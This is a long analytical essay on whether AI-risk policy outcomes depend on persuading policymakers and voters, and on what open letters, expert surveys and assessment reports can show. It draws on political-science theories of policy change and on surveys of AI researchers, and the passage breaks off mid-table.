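# Persuasion, expert consensus and AI policy

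## The claim that outcomes depend on changed minds

AI policy is the body of laws, standards and company rules that govern how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate about it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Part of that debate concerns existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Many people who work on these risks believe that analysis affects outcomes only once it changes the minds of policymakers (elected or appointed officials who can make, block or carry out a public decision) or voters. To persuade them, they often rely on collective expert statements, which are public positions that many experts write or sign, or that a survey finds many experts hold.

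The claim is that analysis affects an outcome only if someone with power over that outcome acts differently because of it. That person could be a legislator, a chief executive who delays a model, or an official who drafts a licensing rule. A minister who comes to agree with an analysis but votes as before does not meet this condition. Neither does someone who would have acted the same way without the analysis, which makes the claim hard to check in any single case.

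In this form the claim is close to a truism. People who invoke it usually mean that the person with power must come to believe the analysis, and that this belief is what is most lacking, so effort should go first to persuading that person. This stronger claim does not follow from the weaker one. A senator can vote for an AI safety bill in exchange for a bridge in her state, or because her voters are angry about a data centre, without forming any view on the danger.

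### Six links from analysis to outcome

Several steps lie between a finished analysis and a changed outcome: exposure, belief, policy preference, salience, decision and implementation. Their order can vary (angry voters can make an issue matter to a politician before she has read anything about it), but each step can fail separately.

Exposure means that the policymaker, or someone she listens to, encounters the analysis. *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*, a post-mortem on a US advocacy group, describes a window of attention barely long enough to skim headlines. It adds that most governance research is still several steps away from anything an interested policymaker could implement. Some work does reach policymakers. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, an essay co-written by a former OpenAI researcher. This does not show what he concluded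 or whether he did anything differently afterwards.

The next step is updating, which means changing a belief in response to new information. A reader may fail to update because they find the argument implausible, distrust its source, or already agreed with it. Updating is also hard to measure. Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, gave 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI risk, and 79% said afterwards that their concern had grown. However, 20 of the participants were friends and family, and nobody read an unrelated text for comparison. Participants also rated their own change instead of answering the same question before and after, so some may have reported more concern out of politeness.

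People who share a belief can still have different policy preferences. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar in the US Congress, would prohibit AI systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* also treats frontier AI as a source of national security and public safety risks, but it recommends a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body for frontier AI safety, and a national framework modelled on state laws. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in policies that let it keep building.

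Differing interests don't explain every such split. In *The Flood*, Leicht, a researcher who writes on AI policy, describes a draft federal law that offered real safety gains in exchange for overriding many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups forcefully rejected it because of the override, but Leicht thinks the trade deserved more serious consideration. Both sides wanted safer AI, and more evidence about the danger wouldn't have settled whether to take the deal.

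Salience is how much weight people give an issue compared with others, for instance when they vote. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites polling in which 89% of Britons wanted an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, and an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slows. Politicians can safely ignore even majorities that large if none of those people will base their vote on the issue. In a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, which Wilson cites, 67% of US adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, but 72% worried about AI risks little or not at all.

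A politician who has been persuaded to support a law still needs a majority, a place on the agenda, and no objection from anyone with a veto. If the law passes, implementation depends on whether an agency has the staff, money and technical tests to apply it, and on whether companies comply. A law that nobody can enforce changes little, even if its supporters sincerely believed in it.

### A vote with invented numbers

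Suppose a bill to license frontier AI has 44 votes in a chamber of 100 and needs 51. Its sponsors must win over seven of the 56 opponents, or one in eight. They meet with 28 of them. Fourteen come away convinced that the danger is real, and seven of those decide that this bill is the right response. All seven care enough to break with their party, and the bill passes with 51 votes. If one of the seven had been just as convinced but had voted with her party because she needed its goodwill for a tax vote the following week, the bill would have failed with 50.

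In a chamber where the bill starts with 40 votes, the same campaign would win the same seven converts, but the bill would end at 47 votes, four short of passing. The sponsors would have needed to convert 11 of the 60 opponents, more than one in six. An observer who judged persuasion by whether the bill passed would credit the first campaign with a law and the second with nothing, though both changed the same number of minds.

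If the leader who controls the agenda refuses to hold a vote, 51 supporters of a bill achieve no more than 47. A campaign then has to persuade the leader, or the people who can overrule or replace the leader. So whether a law passes after a campaign is weak evidence of whether the campaign persuaded anyone. Researchers have to examine directly whether the campaign changed minds and whether those changes affected the outcome.

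### What experts assert together

Collective expert statements mostly bear on the belief link. The hope is that a policymaker who cannot judge the technical argument will trust the people who can. Expert consensus is a high degree of agreement on a stated question within a defined group of experts. Perceived consensus is the share of experts a person believes to agree. The two can differ in either direction. The public may think experts are divided when they mostly agree, or may infer from a famous letter an agreement that nobody has measured. A consensus message is a statement of how many experts agree on a claim. The gateway belief model is the hypothesis that raising perceived consensus with such messages changes people's own beliefs and worry, and through them their support for policy.

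Statements of different kinds are evidence for different things, because they differ in which experts enter the count and in what those experts assert.

| Kind of statement | Experts in the count | What they assert |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Those who chose to sign | A short fixed text, often a demand |
| Survey of experts | Members of a defined group who answered | Individual answers to set questions |
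| Assessment report | Authors whom governments or an institution appointed | A judgement of what the evidence supports |
| Jointly authored paper | Authors who chose one another | An argument, often with recommendations |

An open letter shows how many people support a claim, but not what proportion of those who saw it do. The best-known example is the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. Its signatories endorsed a single sentence, which said that the risk of extinction from AI should have the same global priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, reprints the statement in *The Problem* and describes senior researchers as having widely endorsed it. A list of names cannot show how widely, since nobody counted the researchers who saw the statement and declined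 to sign. The signatories also committed themselves to very little, because the statement does not give a probability or a date, or propose a law.

In another 2023 letter, more than 1,000 technology leaders, by Wilson's account, went further and called for a worldwide pause of at least six months in the development of large-scale AI systems. A reader could share their fear and still think the pause would be a mistake. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, noted in its August 2026 newsletter that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for a slowdown option. Any weight the request carries comes from who the signers are and what they may have seen at work. It is weak evidence of the views of colleagues who did not sign.

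Unlike a letter, a survey shows how many people were asked and how many disagreed, though nonresponse and question wording can skew its results. Wilson describes a survey of about 2,700 AI researchers from six leading conferences in which most respondents gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or another catastrophic outcome. This shows at most a consensus that the risk is not negligible, and most of the same researchers could still expect things to turn out well.

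The number of authors on an assessment report, such as those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, means little because somebody selected them. The report's authority comes from its procedure, which requires the authors to cover the whole literature, answer reviewers and state how confident they are. They often do not recommend a policy. A jointly authored paper lets a small group make a more specific case, and every author is responsible for the whole text. But agreement among authors who picked one another for their shared outlook is poor evidence of what the rest of the field thinks.

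### Organisations that put persuasion first

MIRI spent most of its history on technical research but shifted to policy and communications in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT had made governments more willing to discuss extinction. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) says its objective is to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It writes that policymakers will pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand that misaligned smarter-than-human systems would kill everyone. In its view, ordinary bargaining would weaken any bill into an ineffective compromise. Meanwhile, MIRI makes the smaller request that governments and companies prepare the means to halt dangerous development in case they later decide to do so.

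MIRI's strategy is aimed first at policymakers and their staff, then at the advisers they turn to, especially those with a background in national security, and then at the general public. MIRI does not expect to convince a supermajority of recognised AI experts and does not think it has to. In this it differs from campaigners who begin by citing how many experts agree with them.

Taken literally, "if and only if" makes understanding both necessary and sufficient. The voting example counts against sufficiency, because convinced legislators can still lack a majority or a vote. MIRI's reason for addressing the public is that elected officials want to please their constituents and regulation becomes more likely the more the public calls for it. This is hard to reconcile with necessity, because an official who regulates to please voters need not understand anything about misalignment.

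By late 2025, MIRI (2025) could cite a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and members of Congress who said that it had a valuable impact on their thinking. MIRI wrote that it remained to be seen how far this would translate into action. Its median budget for 2026 put $3.2 million into outreach and $2.3 million into research, which suggests that it does not consider analysis finished. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reported six new papers by its governance researchers. The plan they favour in MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* involves building the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for an international halt.

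ControlAI, a nonprofit that briefs parliamentarians on extinction risk, proposes a simpler, two-step plan in *The Direct Institutional Plan*. The first step is to design policies against superintelligence. The second is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including civil servants and journalists as well as lawmakers, and convince them to take a stance on those policies. ControlAI (2026) describes how this awareness should lead to a coalition of countries that pass national bans, agree on international ones and enforce them with inspections and sanctions. ControlAI reasons that countries won't make the real sacrifices prevention requires unless they are genuinely convinced. It counts parliamentary support and debates among its results so far and says the task for 2026 is to turn them into concrete policy change.

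ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* uses the same reasoning to criticise other people's plans. Its main example is METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In ControlAI's account, METR develops tests, improves them, hopes one day to detect something alarming, and passes the finding to a company or government that may or may not act, so the decisive step falls to somebody else. ControlAI makes the same criticism of publishing more papers on AI governance. It's fair to ask of any research plan who has to act on the results, but ControlAI's own campaign also depends on others, one or two steps later. A lawmaker who supports it still has to find a majority, and the majority still needs an agency to enforce the law.

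*An Activist View of AI Governance*, a series of posts by an advocate at the Center for AI Policy, complains that the field has too few advocates. Good ideas "aren't self-spreading or self-enacting", the advocate writes, yet the field has about three governance researchers for every advocate. The ratio is the advocate's own estimate, and the series opens with an appeal for donations to the Center, which later closed.

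People who want more persuasion differ on which audience to address. Wilson starts with the public, believing that public concern drives government action rather than the reverse. MIRI talks to the public but leaves protests and grass-roots organising to others. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* warned in September 2025 that an organised popular constituency would make the policy debate worse. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports his view that the issue is poorly suited to a broad coalition, and notes that little unites striking Hollywood writers, neighbours protesting against a data centre and researchers writing about superintelligence.

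### Organisations that put research or institutions first

In its *Annual Report 2024*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) describes its mission as helping institutions make better AI governance decisions, and says that demand for this work has never been greater. If that is right, some decision-makers are already willing to act but need help deciding what to do. The evidence for this demand comes from GovAI itself, much as the evidence for the shortage of advocates comes from an advocate.

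GovAI also trains people. In 2025, alumni of its programmes went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, and GovAI (2026) planned a larger presence in Washington. Such training can change outcomes without persuading any sitting official, because it changes who works inside the institution. ControlAI objects to plans that rely on placing trusted people in positions of influence, because such positions are few, organisations end up competing for them, and citizens have no say.

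Lawyers at LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, work closer to implementation. According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, its director advised the European AI Office on the code of practice for general-purpose AI and urged the European Parliament to build up the Office's capacity. Legislators had already passed the EU's AI Act by then, but what it would require of developers in practice still depended on the technical text of the code and on how many competent people the Office could hire.

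The argument for putting technical standards first is similar. A legislator who already fears dangerous models cannot write a threshold into law unless somebody has a test that measures it, so a convinced government may still lack the kind of work METR does. OpenAI's blueprint combines this with institution-building by calling for federal bodies that can evaluate frontier systems and identify emerging risks. MIRI also concedes part of the point. In its 2025 update, it lists questions its researchers have yet to answer, such as which legislative steps would require the monitoring of AI chips, and says that concerned politicians need packages they can use at once.

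So the two camps disagree mainly about which link is weakest at present. If persuasion is the bottleneck, there should be many finished proposals without sponsors. *An Activist View of AI Governance* says there is a long list of "orphaned" policies with no champion in politics, but also that nobody has ever worked out their details, which is what one would expect if research were the bottleneck.

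## Theories of how expertise and opinion reach policy

Political scientists and sociologists have several theories of how expert knowledge and public opinion affect laws. The theories differ over who, if anyone, has to change their mind. Each also implies something about what a collective expert statement can achieve, so the history of such statements can be evidence for or against it.

### Supplying the facts

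According to the information deficit model, people disagree with experts because they lack information, and will agree once they have it. Critics named the model and few people defend it openly, but any campaign that expects a fact sheet to change votes relies on something like it. If the model is right, an expert statement should raise concern in nearly everyone who reads it, most of all in people who knew least beforehand.

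Surveys give this little support. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum et al., 2008) combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science viewed it only slightly more favourably. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (Kahan et al., 2012) tested 1,540 US adults on both skills and asked them how serious a risk climate change posed. Those with higher scores were on average slightly less concerned, and disagreement between people with opposing cultural outlooks was greatest among the highest scorers. Neither study gave participants new information, so neither tested the narrower claim of the gateway belief model, that people who wrongly believe experts are divided might change their minds on learning that experts agree.

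Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticise a common picture of how officials use research, in which a lone decision-maker starts with a question, searches for studies, weighs them and applies them. Carol Weiss, who studied the US government's use of social research, thought this could happen only if an extraordinary number of conditions coincided. AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 paper, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, lists them. Officials must face a well-defined decision that depends at least partly on information, and have the authority to make it. The research must answer their question clearly, reach them while they are still deciding, and not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss accepted that single studies sometimes change decisions, but usually minor ones.

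Researchers now commonly distinguish instrumental, conceptual and symbolic uses of research. In instrumental use, as Landry describes it, a single study leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made. In conceptual use, which is slower, research supplies ideas that change how officials see a problem. Weiss thought most social research had its influence this way. Conaway, who has worked between research and education policy, quotes her remark that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Weiss had some reservations about this process, since wrong ideas spread the same way and sensational findings can crowd out important ones. In symbolic use, an official cites research to defend a position she already holds, or commissions a study to deflect criticism.

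A one-sentence warning about extinction can hardly be used instrumentally, because it recommends no particular decision. If it had conceptual influence, officials who had ignored the risk would begin to discuss it in their own terms, perhaps years later. A senator who quotes the warning to support a bill she drafted the year before is using it symbolically. So how often legislators mention a statement is poor evidence that it influenced them.

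### Waiting for a policy window

Weiss's conditions include good timing, which is central to the theory that the political scientist John Kingdon set out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as a theory of policymaking under ambiguity, where people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon separates three streams of activity. In the problem stream, accidents, statistics and campaigns lead people to see a condition they had tolerated as a problem that government should solve. In the policy stream, specialists work on solutions and discard those that look unworkable, too expensive or contrary to prevailing values. The politics stream consists of the national mood, pressure from interest groups, and who holds office.

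A policy window opens when the streams come together for a short time. A "policy entrepreneur", who may be a legislator, official or lobbyist, then tries to attach a solution to the problem while politicians are willing to act. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that the solution usually has to exist already, because attention moves on before anyone can develop one. Most windows close unused. An idea can also reach the agenda and then fail. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts an idea as successful only when government formally adopts it over its competitors.

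The same expert statement could therefore have no effect in one year and a large effect in the next. It should matter most soon after an alarming event, if a draft law is ready and the governing party wants to act. This partly supports both sides of the dispute over whether research or persuasion should come first, because drafts must exist before the window opens and someone must then promote them.

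Kingdon's theory is easy to apply and hard to refute. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, argues that its flexible concepts fit almost any case and that most scholars use them superficially. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) say the theory does not make clear who the actors in each stream are. If a researcher decides that a window was open only because a law passed, no failed bill can count against the theory. To test it fairly, researchers would need to define the signs of an open window before they know the outcome.

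### The US federal AI agenda, 2016 to 2020

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) used Kingdon's theory to study early AI policy in the United States. He asked whether the agenda followed a traditional concern with growth and national competition or a newer concern with social harm and public participation. He read 63 documents, about 2,300 pages, that the federal government had listed as key to its AI strategy, and coded more than 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and experts they mentioned.

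Ethics appeared in 57 of the 63 documents and innovation in 59, but innovation was the most frequent theme in 40 documents and ethics in only 12. Nearly 96% of the events that the documents cited as reasons to pay attention to AI concerned things like technical advances, industry adoption or military rivalry, and hardly any concerned scandals or protests. Agencies often treated public trust as a way to get people to adopt AI. The four most common solutions, which made up 53% of all those mentioned, were cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training for workers.

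Schiff draws two explanations from Kingdon's policy stream. The first is that some ethical aims had no workable solution. The Commerce Department and its standards agency reported broad agreement that AI standards should cover ethics, but doubted that the science needed to write such standards existed yet. The second is that other proposals, such as reducing inequality, may have gone beyond what US policymakers would accept. Schiff also suggests that agencies narrowed broad commitments by interpreting them within their usual remits, so a road-safety agency would take up vehicle safety but not inequality.

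Warnings from prominent people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk barely appear in the documents. Artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) came up too rarely for Schiff to include it among the main problems. Yet experts from government and industry dominate the proposed solutions, while only 13 documents mention public opinion as a consideration. Influence therefore seems to have depended more on an expert's position in government or industry than on fame.

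This fits Kingdon's theory but doesn't test it against other theories. Symbolic use would also produce documents that endorse ethics in their introductions and neglect it in their recommendations. Schiff says a shortage of skilled advocates could also explain the pattern. Schiff coded the documents alone. Nearly all of them came from the executive branch, and the latest are from 2020, before ChatGPT and the expert statements of 2023.

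### Experts inside government

An epistemic community is a network of experts who share causal beliefs and policy aims, and whom governments consult when they are uncertain. Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of *International Organization* adds that members share values and standards for judging evidence. In his account, leaders facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know their own interests. They turn to experts, often after a shock, and the experts explain the causes, identify options and rule some of them out. If members then take posts in ministries and international bodies, their influence can outlast the crisis. The special issue applies this account to cases including nuclear arms control and protecting the ozone layer.

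By Haas's definition, the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement do not form an epistemic community, because signing did not require them to agree on the causes of the danger or on a remedy. In his theory, experts' influence depends more on whether like-minded experts advise the ministries that draft the rules than on how many people sign a letter. GovAI's programmes come closer to the route he describes because their alumni have joined government bodies, though alumni of the same programme may not agree on policy either.

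Haas notes that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, to share the blame if it goes wrong, or to defend waiting. When experts divide into factions, politics tends to settle the issue. In the same special issue, Ikenberry found that agreement among economists after the Second World War shaped policy only in areas removed from political conflict. AI policy may have been removed from political conflict in 2016, but it no longer is.

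It is less clear how much the experts need to agree. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American arms control community was several factions with common ground against their rivals. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objects that most research on epistemic communities concerns scientists and single cases. Those cases were mostly chosen because experts seemed to matter, so they cannot show how often equally united experts failed to influence policy.

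### Beliefs that resist evidence

Paul Sabatier introduced the advocacy coalition framework in 1988 to explain long political conflicts with experts on both sides, which Haas's account does not cover. A coalition consists of legislators, officials, researchers, journalists and lobbyists who share basic beliefs and coordinate over a decade or more. Their deepest beliefs concern values such as liberty and equality. Their next deepest, called "policy core" beliefs, concern the issue itself, such as whether government should be able to stop a company from training a model. Secondary beliefs cover details such as the size of a reporting threshold or the budget of an agency.

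Coalition members accept evidence that supports their core beliefs and look for faults in evidence that contradicts those beliefs. They give up secondary beliefs more easily, partly because they can accept a better threshold, for example, and still pursue the same goal. Sabatier expected opponents to learn from each other mainly when good data exist and they meet in a professional forum that both sides respect. Large policy changes usually need a shock from outside, such as an economic crisis or a change of government.

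If the framework is right, an open letter will encourage the coalition that already agrees with it, while opponents question the signatories' motives. An assessment report with authors from both sides is more likely to change opponents' minds, but mostly about details. For example, a legislator who opposes licensing might read such a report and accept a new rule for reporting incidents. The framework's weakness is that researchers can label any belief "secondary" after it has changed. To test the framework, they have to classify the beliefs before the evidence arrives.

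Most voters belong to no coalition and follow policy only loosely. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) attributes their opinions to elite cues, which are signals from party leaders and other prominent people. A message can change someone's opinion only if that person receives and accepts it. Attentive people receive more messages but are also better at recognising and rejecting those that conflict with their politics. People answer poll questions from whichever considerations come to mind, so their answers can shift with recent news.

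The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that she receives it multiplied by the chance that she then accepts it. The invented figures below are for voters whose party leaders either back or oppose an expert warning.

| Attention to politics | Receive the warning | Accept it if leaders back it | Changed | Accept it if leaders oppose it | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 90% | 9% | 90% | 9% |
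| Medium | 50% | 90% | 45% | 60% | 30% |
| High | 90% | 90% | 81% | 10% | 9% |

If leaders of all parties back the warning, the most attentive voters change their opinions most. Once a party's leaders oppose it, the party's most attentive supporters hardly move, and moderately attentive people change most. An expert statement should therefore affect the public most before the parties take sides. Afterwards, who repeats it should matter more than how many experts signed it. Zaller may overstate how much voters depend on leaders. *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock 2011) reports two experiments in which people with real information about a policy responded to that information at least as much as to party cues.

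### Outcomes that move without persuasion

Policy can also change without policymakers changing their minds. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to gain. Ten companies facing a costly rule will hire lobbyists, while most of the millions of citizens who would each benefit slightly from it won't. Lobbying can also make an expert statement look more influential than it is. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes laws against Sunday liquor sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because the laws closed their legal competitors. If a large AI developer supports licensing that its smaller rivals cannot afford, the scientists who asked for licensing may get credit for what the developer's lobbying achieved.

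Electoral replacement changes roll-call votes by changing which legislators cast them. Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, used very close elections to the US House to test whether representatives adjust their votes when their electoral position strengthens or weakens. They found almost no adjustment, and votes depended mainly on which candidate had won. If this holds for AI, roll-call votes should change more after elections than after expert statements, and a campaign would achieve more by helping sympathetic candidates than by briefing hostile incumbents.

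A change in costs can have the same effect without an election. A court ruling that makes developers pay for damage, or a cheap method of testing models, could lead a company that opposed regulation to support it, even if its view of the danger hasn't changed. People dispute how much the ozone treaty owed to cheaper substitutes for the chemicals it banned. Timing helps to identify this mechanism, because the companies whose costs changed should change their positions first, and soon after the change in costs.

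Sometimes opinion follows the law. *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (Ofosu et al., 2019) found that antigay bias fell about twice as fast in US states after they legalised same-sex marriage. But in states that never did so themselves, bias rose after the Supreme Court imposed legalisation nationally. A law can also leave opinion largely unchanged. Some supporters of the 1996 US welfare reform hoped it would improve attitudes to welfare and its recipients, but *A Public Transformed?* (Soss and Schram, 2007) found that it did little to improve either.

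Any of these mechanisms may still have involved persuasion. For example, someone may have persuaded a donor to fund the winning candidate, or a research agency to pay for the cheaper test.

### Whether public opinion drives policy

Campaigns that start with the public assume that politicians respond to what voters want. Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, identified 357 substantial changes in US public opinion between 1935 and 1979 and checked whether policy changed afterwards. In about a third of the cases, policy did not change. Where it did change, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, and more often when the change in opinion was large, lasting and on a salient issue. Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion often causes policy, but a war or a recession could have changed both, and leaders may have persuaded the public to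 support what they already planned to do.

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, compared the views of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups on 1,779 proposed policy changes covered by US surveys between 1981 and 2002. Once they accounted for the other two groups, the views of middle-income people had almost no effect on whether a proposal became policy. Proposals supported by one in five affluent people became policy about 18% of the time, compared with 45% for proposals supported by four in five.

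Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, reply to Gilens and Page that the middle class and the affluent agreed on about 90% of the proposals in the original study. On the 185 where majorities of the two groups disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argues that Gilens and Page's statistical model is poor at detecting the influence of average citizens. Gilens and Page answer the point about agreement by arguing that citizens who win only when the affluent want the same thing have no power of their own.

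The critics show that policy often matches what ordinary people want, which is compatible with Gilens and Page's claim that their wishes are not the cause. Because ordinary and affluent people have such similar preferences, the data cannot separate their influence very well. For AI policy, the dispute matters most when the two groups disagree, for instance if most voters want a slowdown and affluent investors do not. Both sides allow that popular changes can fail. In Gilens and Page's data, even changes that 80% of the public favoured became policy only about 43% of the time. On AI, Schiff (2022), in *Setting the Agenda for AI*, found that the public did not seem to play a key role in drawing policymakers' attention to ethical issues.

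### When more science prolongs a conflict

In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), Daniel Sarewitz argues that further research can make a dispute about values harder to settle. Disciplines study different parts of a problem, so each side can find respectable evidence that suits its values. In the conflict over genetically modified crops, for example, plant geneticists tend to emphasise control over the plant, while ecologists emphasise unpredictable effects on its surroundings. More research gives both sides more to cite, and whoever prefers the status quo can always ask for more certainty. Sarewitz thinks politicians should settle their goals first, then use science to pursue them.

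If he is right, a new AI risk report would lead to longer and more technical arguments between the same opponents. But some disputes do depend on facts. Two legislators might both accept strict licensing if they thought the chance of catastrophe exceeded 1%, and disagree only about whether it does. And no one could have weighed the ozone layer against spray cans before chemists found a connection between them. Oreskes and Conway's *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) suggests another reason disputes persist: in several cases, including tobacco, industry paid to promote doubt after the evidence had become strong.

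Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007) is about what experts should do when values conflict and the evidence is uncertain. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice to the policy she prefers, while an honest broker sets out a wide range of options and their likely consequences so that policymakers can choose according to their own values. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to scientists who present their preferred policy as though the evidence alone required it, because opponents then learn to treat science as another lobby. The 2023 pause letter was open advocacy, but the extinction statement is harder to classify because it sets a priority without proposing a policy.

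Donner (2014), in *Finding your place on the science–advocacy continuum*, replies that no sharp line separates the roles, since values already influence what scientists choose to discuss in public. Listing options also involves values. An expert who believes most of the options end in disaster would mislead policymakers by presenting them as comparable choices. Pielke could answer that a broker may describe the disaster if she also reports how many competent colleagues expect it.

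### Predictions that evidence can test

| Theory | What to expect after an expert statement | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Information deficit | Concern rises, most among the least informed | Readers learn the facts but keep their views |
| Conceptual use | Officials slowly adopt its ideas | Years later, officials frame the issue as before |
| Symbolic use | Politicians cite it for positions they already held | Opponents change position and credit it |
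| Policy windows | Little happens unless a crisis, a ready solution and political will coincide | Similar statements have equal effects in quiet and urgent periods |
| Epistemic communities | United experts with official posts shape the rules | Such experts do no better than outside signatories |
| Advocacy coalitions | Opponents yield on details only | Core positions change without an outside shock |
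| Elite cues | The public follows its party leaders | Voters move equally whatever their leaders say |
| Organised interests | Policy follows the best-organised groups | Strict rules pass against united industry opposition |
| Electoral replacement | Votes change when new members arrive | Sitting members change their votes in large numbers |
| Changed costs | Positions shift when costs do | Positions shift while costs stay the same |
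| Law before opinion | Support grows after a law takes effect | Support is just as high beforehand, or never grows |
| Sarewitz on value conflict | The same sides argue with more evidence | New findings bring opponents to agree |

More than one of these theories can be right about the same law. Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident, and a senator revives a bill she wrote two years earlier. Her party's leaders endorse it, a large developer drops its opposition because insurers now demand the tests the bill would require, and the bill's preamble quotes an expert statement. At least five rows of the table fit this case. To decide between them, a researcher would need to know when the draft, the endorsement and the insurers' demand appeared, and have some evidence of what the senator would have done without the statement. The theories also include no figures for how many people a statement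 persuades, how long the effect lasts, or how often seven converted votes are enough.

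## Surveys of AI experts and what they agree on

A consensus message is accurate only if the experts agree, and whether AI experts agree depends heavily on the question. Most survey respondents think researchers should take catastrophic risks seriously. But they give very different probabilities of extinction, differ by decades on when powerful systems will arrive, and split evenly on whether development should speed up or slow down.

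### Whom the surveys asked

The longest-running series of expert surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four waves, ranging from 352 respondents in 2016 to 2,778 in 2023. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Respondents were selected for publishing AI research, whether or not they had studied its risks.

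For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 answers, also a response rate of about 10%. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Field also emailed PhD students and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge, and 9% of the respondents worked on AI safety. Respondents rated nine statements on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

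Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) sought specialists in AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study hosted by MIT. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Some were invited and others nominated themselves. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 20% completed the survey. The team ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers.

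The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists every month, along with members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

### Whether the risk deserves attention

Experts agree most about the most modest claims. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. In AI Impacts' latest wave, 72% wanted more AI safety research. Yet 43% of Field's respondents also agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements about catastrophic risks, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, since someone can think a risk deserves attention and still find the warnings exaggerated. But a campaigner who quotes only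 the 77% leaves out the important fact that many respondents think the risks are overstated.

Agreement also falls when experts compare extinction with other dangers. AI Impacts asked which scenarios over the next thirty years warranted substantial or extreme concern. False information such as deepfakes worried 83% of respondents, and powerful AI with badly set goals worried 46%. Portfolio also mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to pick three of 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice at 27%, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if the panel had picked at random. These surveys therefore support concern about AI catastrophe better than they support the 2023 extinction statement's ranking of it alongside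 pandemics and nuclear war.

### One set of answers, several headlines

AI Impacts asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapts the question, reports that the median answer in 2023 was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. By December 2024, the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. The two waves had different respondents, so the increase doesn't show that individual researchers changed their minds.

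The mean is higher because a minority of researchers give very high answers. If ten researchers answered 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 14, 20, 40 and 80%, their median would be 10% and their mean about 18%. If the one who answered 80% had not responded, the median would still be 10%, but the mean would be about 11%.

AI Impacts also pooled the latest wave's answers to three versions of its question, which came from 1,489 people. A newspaper could truthfully print any of the headlines in this table.

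| Summary of the 2024 answers | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
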